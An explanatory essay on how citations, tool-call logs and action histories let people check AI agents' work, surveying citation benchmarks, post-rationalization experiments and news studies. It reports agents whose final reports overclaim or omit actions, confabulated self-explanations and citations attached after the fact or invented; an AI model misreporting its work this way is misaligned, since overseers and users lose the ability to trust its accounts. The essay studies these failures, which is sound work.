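# Citations, tool-call logs and action histories as checkable records of AI work

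## Records an AI system leaves and accounts it writes

AI systems increasingly carry out whole tasks for their users, such as comparing insurance policies, repairing computer programs and booking trains. Users seldom watch the work, so they have to judge it afterwards. The system writes an account of what it did, in a plan, a running commentary or a closing summary. It also leaves records, such as the code it ran, that somebody can check without relying on that account. The most common are citations, tool-call logs and action histories. They differ in who or what produces them, and so in what someone can establish by checking the work against them.

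An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a file editor or a command line. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more directly it acts in the world towards long-term goals, and the less a human intervenes or specifies how. A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that carries out its requests and returns the results. Some researchers use "scaffold" to mean much the same thing. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop that takes user input and uses a language model to generate tool calls or replies. The model and harness are separate pieces of software, and the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted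 at MIT, lists the Codex harness as open source and the models inside it as closed.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle. At each turn, the model either writes a final response to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text the model has received so far, and queries the model again with this longer text. The cycle repeats until the model writes its final response.

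### One run, taken apart

Suppose a user asks an agent which of two shops sells a certain kettle for less, including delivery. The model requests three web pages, one after another, and the harness keeps a list as it fetches them.

| Time | Tool call | Result (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | Open shop A's kettle page | Price €32 |
| 14:02:15 | Open shop A's delivery page | Standard delivery €6 |
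| 14:02:20 | Open shop B's kettle page | Price €35, free delivery |

The AI system then tells the user that shop B is cheaper, at €35 against €38. It links to shop B's kettle page and explains, "I compared totals because shop A charges for delivery."

Each row of the table shows a tool call, which is one request by the model with its arguments (here, the address of a page), and the result that the harness returned. The tool-call log is the ordered list of these calls and results. The link is a citation, a pointer from a statement in the answer to a source that supposedly supports it. A source supports a statement if a reader of the source would agree that the statement is there. Shop B's page supports the figure of €35 but not the word "cheaper", because the reader also needs shop A's two pages to check that, and the answer doesn't link to them.

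The whole closing message is the final report. The sentence about totals is narrated reasoning, text in which the model describes its thinking. The term covers both a full chain of thought, which is the working that many models write out before they answer, and a summary of it. If the user had also asked the agent to buy the kettle, the run would have left an action history, an ordered account of what changed outside the model, such as an order placed or a card charged. That history can come from the log or from the shop's own systems. Most interfaces show a mixture of these, sometimes with screenshots, and everything on display is usually called the trace.

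### Who writes what

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, divide what a coding agent leaves behind into a stated plan, an executed log and a self-report, which is the final report in the sense above. In the kettle run, the plan might have been a line such as "I'll check prices and delivery charges at both shops." The model writes the plan before acting and the report afterwards. The harness records each call in the log, and because the model doesn't write the log, it can be used to check both the plan and the report. In the sessions the two researchers studied, a final report mentioned only about one in eleven executed actions.

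Records and accounts overlap somewhat, because the model chooses the arguments of every tool call and a log is therefore full of the model's own words. The harness records that the call was made, its place in the sequence, and what came back. Some harnesses also give the model a task-list tool, so its plan appears in the log as a tool call. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 24,066 such calls in 1,211 of their sessions. Such an entry is good evidence that the model wrote down a plan at that moment, but no evidence that the agent followed it.

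Citations are mixed in a similar way, because the model typically writes the citation but the cited page exists independently of the model. Coding agents have extended citations from web pages to logs. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* presents citations of terminal logs and test outputs, the text that commands and automated tests print when they run, as "verifiable evidence of its actions". In an addendum to a system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, OpenAI says it trained Codex to provide this evidence. Citing is therefore a learned behaviour that can go wrong like any other model output, although the terminal log being cited comes from the run itself.

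### Where the idea of relying on outside records came from

OpenAI's December 2023 white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, gives reasons to keep a separate record of an agent's work even when the agent can describe that work itself. Early research had already found that models sometimes do not rely on the reasoning they write in their chain of thought, so users who trust it as a convenient way to understand an action and spot errors may feel safer than they should. The chains were also growing too long for a person to follow. In OpenAI's view, asking the agent to justify itself afterwards does not help, because it is likely to confabulate, or make up a plausible story.

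The white paper therefore recommends that companies give users a "ledger of actions taken by the agent". A ledger takes less of the user's time than approving each step, so it can cover many more actions. But the user sees these actions only after they have happened, so OpenAI wants them to be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. The same passage suggests showing the agent's reasoning next to the actions for context.

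Chan and colleagues made the broader institutional proposal in January 2024. They use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they assess three ways to get it. Agent identifiers mark an interaction as involving an AI agent, or a particular one. Real-time monitoring flags problematic behaviour while it happens, and does not require anyone to store anything. Activity logs record certain inputs and outputs of an agent for later study. Both the deployer, the company that runs the agent, and the provider of a tool or service can keep such logs. The deployer has access to all of the agent's inputs and outputs, whereas a flight-booking site has only the requests that reached it. In the kettle case, shop A's web server could hold its own record, written by neither the model nor the harness, of the visit to the delivery page.

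An activity log, as Chan and colleagues describe it, may cover more than tool calls. It can include the agent's internal reasoning and self-critique, which are still accounts the agent wrote, even when they are saved in a log. It can also be coarse, keeping only high-level summaries or samples of what the agent did.

Chan and colleagues based their 2024 proposal on accountability. Investigators need to trace the cause of a harm and tie an agent's behaviour to the choices of particular users, and regulators need to know how far people depend on agents. Their models are the ways people already oversee those to whom they delegate, such as employers' performance reviews and shareholders' audits, and they cite US rules on flight recorders and brokers' records as examples of established logging. They stop short of recommending immediate adoption, mainly because of the risks to privacy and of concentrated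 power. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite the proposal as arguing for outside mechanisms because nobody can assume self-description to be reliable, but that argument comes from the OpenAI white paper. The two arguments are compatible but require different logs, since a user who distrusts the final report needs a log they can read today, while an investigator needs one that still exists after the accident.

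*Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares AI agents with human agents. Developers can build AI agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, which no employer can do with an employee. In that respect, an AI agent's actions are arguably easier to inspect than a person's. But visibility into those actions is still limited in practice, partly because agents work at a speed and scale that ordinary monitoring cannot match.

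### Accounts derived afterwards

A log of several hundred commands is harder to read than a log of three page visits, so interface designers have looked for something friendlier. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) has the most developed vocabulary for this. It starts from two gaps that the design theorist Donald Norman described for any interactive system. The Gulf of Execution is the difficulty of working out what to enter to get what one wants, and the Gulf of Evaluation is the difficulty of understanding the system's current state. In traditional software the user picks the operations, such as deleting a word, whereas with modern AI the user describes an outcome and the system picks the operations. This changes where the difficulties arise, and the paper sorts them under three headings.

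Specification alignment is agreement on what the system should produce. The request "Write a TODO app" leaves open the programming language, the platform and the features, so a coding assistant might first return a fuller description for the user to correct. Process alignment is agreement on how the system should do the work, such as which software libraries to use. It gives the user some control over the process, and Terry and colleagues say this implies that being able to observe and audit the process is valuable too. Evaluation alignment means helping the user verify and understand the result, perhaps by running the new app in an isolated environment. In the kettle example, whether delivery counts is a matter of specification, which pages to open is a matter of process, and whether €35 is correct is a matter of evaluation.

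Each of these has a corresponding gulf, and the one that matters most for records is the Process Gulf. It consists of the differences in how a person and an AI reach the same outcome and in the representations they use. A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, starts with visual noise and refines it step by step into a picture, which is not how people paint. Terry and colleagues doubt that designers can fully bridge this gulf without enormous advances in the study of the inner workings of neural networks. However, much useful control does not require understanding AI at that level.

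One of their bridges is the surrogate process, a simplified and separately derived account of how an AI reached its output, which the user can read and often edit. The name comes from surrogate models, which are simple models built to interpret complicated ones. Their example is a spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues. The user types a request in plain language, and a language model generates code for it. The tool hides the code and uses a fixed procedure to translate it into pseudocode, a step-by-step description in near-ordinary English. The user corrects any step that looks wrong and resubmits the description, and the system generates new code from it. Participants in the study found the pseudocode useful for understanding and debugging the code.

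The translation from code to pseudocode is deterministic, so the same code always yields the same description. If the translation rules are sound, a user can reasonably take the pseudocode as an account of the code. Terry and colleagues call it a representation of the system's "actual, underlying process", which is fair if "process" means the computation that will run on the spreadsheet. The pseudocode does not show how the language model came to write that code rather than some other code.

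The harness records a log entry by entry during the run, whereas a surrogate is constructed later to explain the work. Suppose that, in the kettle run, the agent never opened shop A's delivery page and guessed €6. An interface that derived a surrogate from the finished answer might still display "look up both prices, add delivery, choose the lower total", exactly as it would have if the agent had opened the page. The log, however, would have two rows instead of three. The source behind a citation is similarly independent, at least if the agent fetched it during the run, because the page existed before the answer and nobody made it to justify the answer.

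The surrogate is still better for some purposes, because a user can edit pseudocode to get a better result but gains nothing by editing a list of past events. A record can also become an account. If a company finds the full log too long and has a model condense it into a paragraph, the user is reading an account again, however good the log is.

### Three questions a user may ask

Whether an answer is right, whether the system did what it claimed in its final report, and why it did so are separate questions, though people tend to confuse them. If an agent guessed the delivery charge and happened to get €6 right, its answer is correct, but its report is false if it claimed to have checked. An agent can also open all three pages, report its work truthfully and still be wrong because shop B's page is out of date.

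Citations bear mainly on the first question, since the user can open the source and read it. Test outputs serve a similar purpose for code. How easily a person can check a result directly depends on the task. Terry and colleagues note that a person can judge a generated picture at a glance, while the correctness of arbitrary computer code is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can settle it for every program. They also cite the machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on the proof and concluded that they could not certify it. When direct verification is this hard, the history of the work becomes indirect evidence about the result. Terry and colleagues allow for this by placing the Process Gulf partly within Norman's Gulf of Evaluation, since auditing the process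 is akin to checking one's work.

To answer the second question, the user needs to compare the final report with the tool-call log or the action history. If the report includes the claim "I checked delivery at both shops" but the log has no visit to shop A's delivery page, that claim is an overclaim, a statement that the agent's own log contradicts. The comparison is only as reliable as the log, so some engineers want logs to be tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later changes even though the design doesn't prevent them.

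The third question concerns the reasons for an output. Terry and colleagues treat this as a slightly different problem from verifying or understanding the output, and Chan and colleagues distinguish explainability from visibility in a footnote. Narrated reasoning looks like an answer, but OpenAI's warning about confabulation applies to it. The log can show that the agent opened a page before it answered, but not that the page influenced the answer, meaning that without it the answer would have been different or less likely. The sentence "I compared totals because shop A charges for delivery" may be accurate, but the three rows in the kettle log are as consistent with a model that leaned towards shop B from the start as they are with that explanation.

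## Citations: does the source say what the answer says?

A citation can fail because the link is dead, because the page is about another subject, or because the page covers the right subject but doesn't contain the statement. Salesforce AI Research sorts citation errors into these three classes in its slides on LiveResearchBench, a test of AI research tools. A user can find a dead link by clicking it, but has to read the page to find out that it doesn't support the statement.

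### How a citation gets attached

In the simplest arrangement, the model generates a web address or bracketed number in the same way as the words around it. A model without a search tool has to produce the reference from its training, and it can easily produce a plausible author, title and year for a work that doesn't exist. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) quotes earlier research that put the rate of such hallucinated citations between 11% and 57% across commercial models.

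Most assistants now search before they answer. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, describes the usual pattern, retrieval-augmented generation. Software retrieves portions of documents that might be relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then cite a passage by its number. If the software rejects numbers that don't match a retrieved passage, the model can't cite a source that doesn't exist. It can still cite the wrong passage, misstate what the right one contains, or answer from its training data and attach a retrieved page that happens to cover the same subject.

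A second method adds citations after the text is finished. The system takes each statement, searches for a page that fits it, and attaches the best match. RARR, which Luyu Gao and colleagues described in 2023, works this way and also revises statements that conflict with the evidence it finds. Every citation comes from a search result, so the source existed when the system searched. But a search for supporting pages tends to find them, so if nine pages contradict a statement and one repeats it, the system may well attach the one that repeats it. When it finds nothing suitable, it must either leave the statement uncited or attach a poor match. In 2025, Saxena and colleagues compared this approach with citing during generation. Onweller and colleagues summarize the result as a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness.

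In the third method, the system extracts a passage from a document and attaches a pointer to its exact location. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched such a feature for software developers in January 2025. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for the feature, describes how it works. The developer supplies documents and switches citations on. The software divides each document into sentences, or uses divisions the developer has chosen. Claude then writes its answer and marks, in a standardised format, which sentences go with which statement. Finally, the software turns those marks into quoted text and a location, which is a range of characters in a plain text file or a range of pages in a PDF.

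Claude selects the sentences, but the software copies them out of the document, so Claude cannot misquote them or cite page 90 of a 40-page file. Anthropic guarantees that the citations contain valid pointers to the documents supplied. Endex, a financial software firm quoted in the launch announcement by Anthropic (2025), reported that source hallucinations and formatting problems fell from 10% to 0% after it adopted the feature. This is a customer's testimonial, but the result is roughly what one would expect, since the design excludes these errors.

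A citation can point to a real passage that doesn't support the answer's claim. The sample document in Anthropic's documentation has two sentences, "The grass is green. The sky is blue." In the sample answer, the words "the grass is green" carry a pointer to the first sentence. If Claude had written "the grass is green all year" instead, the pointer would still be valid and the quotation exact, but nothing in the document would support "all year". Checking for support requires comparing what the passage and the claim mean, which the software that copies the passage doesn't do.

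An exact quotation can also mislead by leaving out context. The sentence "The drug reduced symptoms by half" may follow one that limits the result to mice. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing larger passages, though this gives the reader more to read. Developers can also send a title and background notes with each document. Claude reads these but cannot cite them, so a statement based on them will have either no citation or a citation to something else.

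In its own evaluations, Anthropic found that the feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most of the citation systems that developers had built themselves. The announcement also describes the citations as references to the passages Claude "uses to generate responses", but a pointer to a passage does not establish that the passage influenced the response.

### Recall and precision

Citation recall and citation precision measure how well an answer's citations support its statements. Recall is the number of statements that their citations fully support, divided by the number of statements that need a citation. It is low when many statements lack an adequate source. Precision is the number of citations that support their statement, divided by the total number of citations, so it is low when many citations are useless.

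Suppose that the agent in the kettle example had written a longer answer, with five statements and eight citations.

| Statement | Pages cited | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A charges €32 | Shop A's kettle page | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| Shop A charges €6 for delivery | Shop A's delivery page; shop A's kettle page | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Shop B delivers free of charge | Shop B's kettle page; shop B's delivery page | 2 of 2 | Yes |
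| The kettle holds 1.7 litres | Manufacturer's page; manual | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| The kettle boils a litre in two minutes | A customer review | 0 of 1 | No |

Four of the five statements have full support, so recall is 4/5, or 0.8. Six of the eight citations support their statement, so precision is 6/8, or 0.75. The statement about the delivery charge lowers precision but not recall, because one of its citations is useless and the other is sufficient on its own. If the agent deleted the statement about boiling time along with its citation, recall would rise to 1 and precision to 6/7.

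Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang applied these measures to commercial products in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Human raters judged answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

Human rating is slow, so ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Tianyu Gao, Howard Yen, Jiatong Yu and Danqi Chen, automated it. A model answers a set of questions using a collection of documents, and a second model checks whether the cited passages support each statement. On questions that ask for long explanations, even the best systems in 2023 lacked complete citation support about half the time.

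ALCE also covers statements that several sources support only in combination, as the three shop pages do for "shop B is cheaper". For recall, it checks whether the cited passages together support the statement. For precision, it counts a citation as irrelevant only if the passage cannot support the statement alone and the remaining passages support it just as well without it. Each of the three shop pages passes, because the comparison needs all three. The kettle's manual would fail if the agent added it as a fourth citation.

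A system can score well on both recall and precision by saying very little. An answer with one statement and one citation that supports it gets a perfect score on both, so the scores are more useful alongside a measure of how much the answer contains.

### Measurements of research agents

Much of the recent work concerns deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Specialists with at least five years' experience wrote the tasks, and the researchers chose the balance of subjects by analysing some 96,000 real user queries. To score citations, a language model extracts pairs of statements and web addresses from each report and merges those that repeat the same fact. Another tool fetches the text of each page,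 and the model judges whether the page provides enough evidence for the statement. Du and colleagues call the share that passes citation accuracy, which is a form of precision.

In the June 2025 results, Perplexity's deep research agent scored 90%, Grok's 84%, Gemini's 81% and OpenAI's 78%. Ordinary models with a search tool ranged from 39% for one of Perplexity's reasoning models to 94% for two versions of Claude. Du and colleagues also counted the supported citations per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 94%, gave about 10 per report, whereas Gemini's agent, which scored 81%, gave about 111.

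These figures depend on the judging as well as the agents. A later copy of the *DeepResearch Bench* results table has Gemini's agent at 78% and OpenAI's at 75%, with Gemini's supported citations up from 111 to 165 per task. In May 2026 the project replaced its judge models because Google had announced that it would retire one of them. The maintainers put scores from the old and new judges on separate leaderboards so that rankings would remain comparable within each.

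Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers test separately for three ways a citation can fail. They ran 14 models as research agents on 130 queries, drawn partly from DeepResearch Bench and partly from BrowseComp, a test of web browsing. A conventional program, without a language model, finds the citations in each report and pairs them with sentences. For each pair, "Link Works" checks whether the address returns accessible content, "Relevant Content" whether the page is on the same topic as the statement, and "Fact Check" whether the page supports the specific facts, numbers and dates. A language model makes the last two judgements.

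The eleven commercial models passed the link check at least 94% of the time and the relevance check at least 80% of the time, but scored between 39% and 77% on Fact Check. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 100% for links, 94% for relevance and 48% for facts. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on facts, at 77%. The three open-source models often failed before the fact check, because they produced a properly cited report for only 17% to 40% of the queries. A user who clicks on a few links and glances at the headlines would therefore be reassured by almost any of the commercial models, including those whose statements failed the fact check more often than they passed.

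Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more searching helps by raising the maximum number of tool calls for two models from 2 to 150.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, Fact Check | Claude Opus 4.6, Fact Check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost about 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 about 22, an average of 42. Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model combining many sources is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations. An agent that searches more may also write about more obscure details, which are harder to support however well it keeps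 track of its sources. The two models also differ so much that we can't predict the size of the effect in any other system.

These two benchmarks don't show that citations got worse between 2025 and 2026, because they tested different kinds of systems. Du and colleagues mostly tested finished commercial products, whereas Onweller and colleagues put the models into an agent with their own instructions. The matching rules differ too. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to all the preceding sentences in that passage that have no citation of their own. Writers often intend this, but sometimes the citation belongs only to the last sentence, and the others then count as failures. Fact Check also gives a zero when the evidence is uncertain. The gap between the link scores and the factual scores is large enough to remain after some adjustment for these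 rules, though I would not rely on any single percentage.

### Where a report loses its sources

Many deep research systems consist of several agents that pass text to one another. Searchers fetch pages and summarise them or take extracts. Researchers turn these into notes with citations, and the main agent, called the orchestrator, assembles the notes into the final report. A fact may be rewritten several times along the way, and its citation has to survive each rewrite. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the children's game of telephone and presents a method for finding the agent that distorted the information.

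The method tests each agent against the inputs it received, assuming those inputs are correct. To check a sentence in a researcher's notes, for example, a language model first looks for every passage in the researcher's inputs that supports it. If these passages don't fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination. If they do, the model sets aside any passages that had no citation and tests again. If the sentence now lacks support, it relied on uncited input. The last step checks the citations on the sentence itself, which may be missing (uncited output) or cover only part of the material behind it (insufficient citations).

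To trace an error in a finished report, the method first checks whether the orchestrator handled the sentence properly. If it did, the method runs the same check on the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continues back until it finds an error or reaches an original web page. It takes the text of those pages from the run's own log, which avoids paywalls and later changes to the pages. The log also records the addresses the system retrieved, so the method can discard any citation to an address the system never visited.

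Hirsch and colleagues applied this to the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, using 20 of its tasks. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose at the orchestrator. Its researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences sampled, against 30.9% for the orchestrator, but not everything in a researcher's notes reaches the report. The procedure also biases the result towards the orchestrator, because it starts there and stops at the first error it finds, so a sentence that both agents mishandled counts as the orchestrator's error.

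The kinds of error differed between systems. In about 70% of the errors at AI-Q's orchestrator, the information was in its inputs but the citation was missing or incomplete. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal numbers of its own notes, which are useless to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to sources that didn't contain them. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that this difference arises because TrajectoryKit's orchestrator runs on a much smaller model than the other two, but they acknowledge that they didn't test this by swapping the models.

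Agents that worked on one document at a time made few mistakes. AI-Q's searcher made errors in only 3.8% of the extracts it took from single pages, but in 62% of the sentences where it summarised all the results of a search together. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes. On 50 English tasks, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. In a separate experiment, they kept the notes and added the instruction "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the orchestrator. Recall rose to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The quality of the reports hardly changed in either experiment. The gains in recall are modest relative to their standard errors of three to four points, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks, but both changes are easy to make.

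### How automatic checkers work, and where they err

All of these results except the 2023 human ratings come from automatic support checkers. A typical checker divides the answer into statements, matches citations to statements, fetches each cited page, and asks a language model whether the page's text supports the statement. Researchers call this last step an entailment test. Each step can introduce errors.

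Matching citations to statements is hard, as the rule about preceding sentences shows. A checker can't fetch the page the agent read if the site blocks automated visitors, charges for access or has since changed the page. Some checkers shorten long pages to save money. Onweller and colleagues give their relevance judge only the first 5,000 characters, so it can miss a relevant passage further down. Hirsch and colleagues leave tables out of their evaluation, although readers might want to check the figures in them.

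The entailment test can also be wrong. Onweller and colleagues cite AttributionBench, a 2024 test of automatic checkers, on which even a specially trained GPT-3.5 scored only about 80% on a measure that weights supported and unsupported statements equally. Current models are much stronger, but language models used as judges have known biases, including rating text they generated more highly. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

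Checking citations is difficult partly because people also disagree about whether a source supports a sentence. Hirsch and colleagues had two graduate students label each of 50 sentences, with a third to settle disputes. The first two students' agreement, before disputes were settled, was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic method matched the final human label exactly for 76% of the sentences, or 0.62 on the same scale. In the news study described below, a Spanish journalist objected when ChatGPT wrote that a politician lacked "experience", because the source suggested that he lacked "preparation", though some readers would accept that wording.

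Even a fairly accurate checker can distort the overall figure. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 citations, of which 900 support their statement, and a checker classifies both good and bad citations correctly 85% of the time. It will wrongly flag 135 of the good citations and correctly flag 85 of the bad ones. The checker would then report a precision of 0.78 when the true value is 0.90, and most of the citations it flagged would be fine. A developer can still use it to compare two versions of a system if its errors affect both equally. A user who wants to know whether a particular citation supports its statement should treat a flag as a reason to open the page.

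A related type of checker searches for evidence on whether a claim is true in any source, not only the cited one. *DeepFact* (2026) introduces one for deep research reports. It reached 83.4% accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, while the best earlier research agents and traditional fact-checkers scored 14.3 and 24.9 points lower, respectively. The accuracy of the benchmark's human experts rose to 90.9% after several rounds of auditing and revising disputed labels, which suggests that experts do better when reviewing a reasoned verdict than when labelling claims from scratch.

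### News answers, judged by journalists

The largest recent study with human judges is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorial slant. They found at least one significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20%.

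Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be about 18% instead of 31%. The 31% is not directly comparable with a precision score because, besides answers whose sources don't support them, it counts answers with no sources and answers that make false claims about where information came from.

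The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) collects examples of citation errors. ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040" that doesn't exist. Gemini told a Lithuanian broadcaster that US tariffs covered "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Asked about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk, Gemini named Radio France as its source but linked to a video from Britain's *Telegraph* newspaper that contained none of the information in the answer.

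A citation can support an answer that is out of date. Copilot answered that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, and it accurately cited a Canadian news story from 2023. The answer was wrong because Sweden had joined in 2024. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death, even though the source it cited had the correct information. A user who opened the cited source would have caught ChatGPT's error but not Copilot's.

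The full headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), puts the rate of misrepresentation at 45%. This overstates the case, because the 45% includes answers whose only fault was missing context or a missing source. The questions also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users don't do. The broadcasters have a stake in the result too, since they are asking regulators and AI companies for more control over how assistants use their work. But professional journalists are well placed to judge whether an answer matches their own reporting. When the BBC compared its new ratings with those from its earlier study, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51% to 37%. The products have changed again since mid-2025, so the findings about kinds of error are likely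 to stay useful for longer than the percentages.

### Invented cases in court

Checking whether a source exists is far easier than checking what it supports, and the existence check should be most reliable in court filings. A reference to a court decision includes the parties' names and the place of publication, so a lawyer can look it up in a legal database in about a minute. Lawyers have a professional duty to get such references right, and their opponents have good reason to look for mistakes.

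In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline in New York, the claimant's lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find them. One of the claimant's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was, but he needed to check a record outside ChatGPT. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

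The case received worldwide publicity, but the practice continued. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors in filings, and by autumn 2025 it held several hundred entries from many countries. It includes only cases where a court noticed the errors and wrote about them, so the true number is higher. Besides invented decisions, the entries include false quotations and real decisions that don't support the argument the lawyer cited them for. Searching for the name of the case would not have revealed those errors.

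## Citations: did the source shape the answer?

A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can name the capital without reading anything. If it then cites a retrieved page that states the same fact, any measure of citation precision or recall will count the citation as correct, although the answer would have been the same without the page. These measures test whether the page supports the statement, which a reader can check by comparing the two. Checking whether the page influenced the statement requires finding out what the model would have written without the page.

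*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls sources that support a statement corroborative and sources that led the model to write it contributive. The Berlin page is only corroborative. If a model misreads a page and writes something false, that page is only contributive, so a search for supporting sources would not find the cause of the error.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation "faithful" only if the model retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page had a causal effect on the statement. It uses "post-rationalization" for answering from memory and then looking for a page that agrees. Systems that add citations to a finished text, such as RARR, do this by design. A model that writes its citations along with the answer may also do this, and the output can look identical either way.

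### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave the model real search questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and recorded which passage it cited for which phrases. They then copied a cited phrase, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. A phrase without context is a poor reason to cite a passage, so they took a new citation to the altered passage as a sign that the model was matching words.

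When the altered passage came from a random document, the model cited it in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. The paper's abstract presents this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which is misleading. The 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited in an experiment designed to elicit such citations, and it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

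In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentions neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still available.

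Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to a relevant but previously uncited passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases. On a fourth set, based on other web text, it moved in 2.9%. The control rate was zero on all four sets because removing the planted words restores the original prompt and therefore the original answer.

The control makes more difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. With the planted words, the new answer cited between 79% and 90% of these passages somewhere. Without them, the figure was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen the passages because the answer cited them, so the high rate with planting does not by itself show widespread post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the effect of planting was 11 to 20 percentage points.

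The new rates are much lower than 57%, but Khan and Bhuyan didn't test Command R+, and they changed the scoring. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases where the old phrase reappeared in the new answer, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. The difference could come from the model, the scoring or both.

Khan and Bhuyan also point out a more innocent explanation for the moved citations. Once a passage contains the planted phrase, a model following the instruction to answer from the passages has some reason to cite that passage. Their prompt also required exactly one citation per sentence, so a model that would have cited both passages had to drop one. But the model gave the same Ledger answer before the researchers altered the plot summary, so it didn't need the planted phrase.

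The same paper tests whether training helps. Khan and Bhuyan compared the Qwen model with three search agents that other groups had built from it with reinforcement learning, mostly by rewarding correct final answers. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the model cites the page it used. None of the agents cited more faithfully than Qwen. One was 3 points worse on the web-text questions, and the other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. Because the agents received fixed passages instead of searching, the experiment doesn't show how they cite when they choose their own pages.

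*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines how a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, decides whether to cite a document. The researchers ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to find which ones switched the citation on or off. An early step matched names in the document, such as "Uganda", to the same names in the question. The model's internal state when it produced the answer was not among the strongest influences on the decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering. They studied only one small model answering simple one-fact questions, and larger models may work differently.

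### Removing a source

A more direct test of influence is to delete a source and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. The score for a source is

log P(answer, given all sources) − log P(answer, given all sources except this one)

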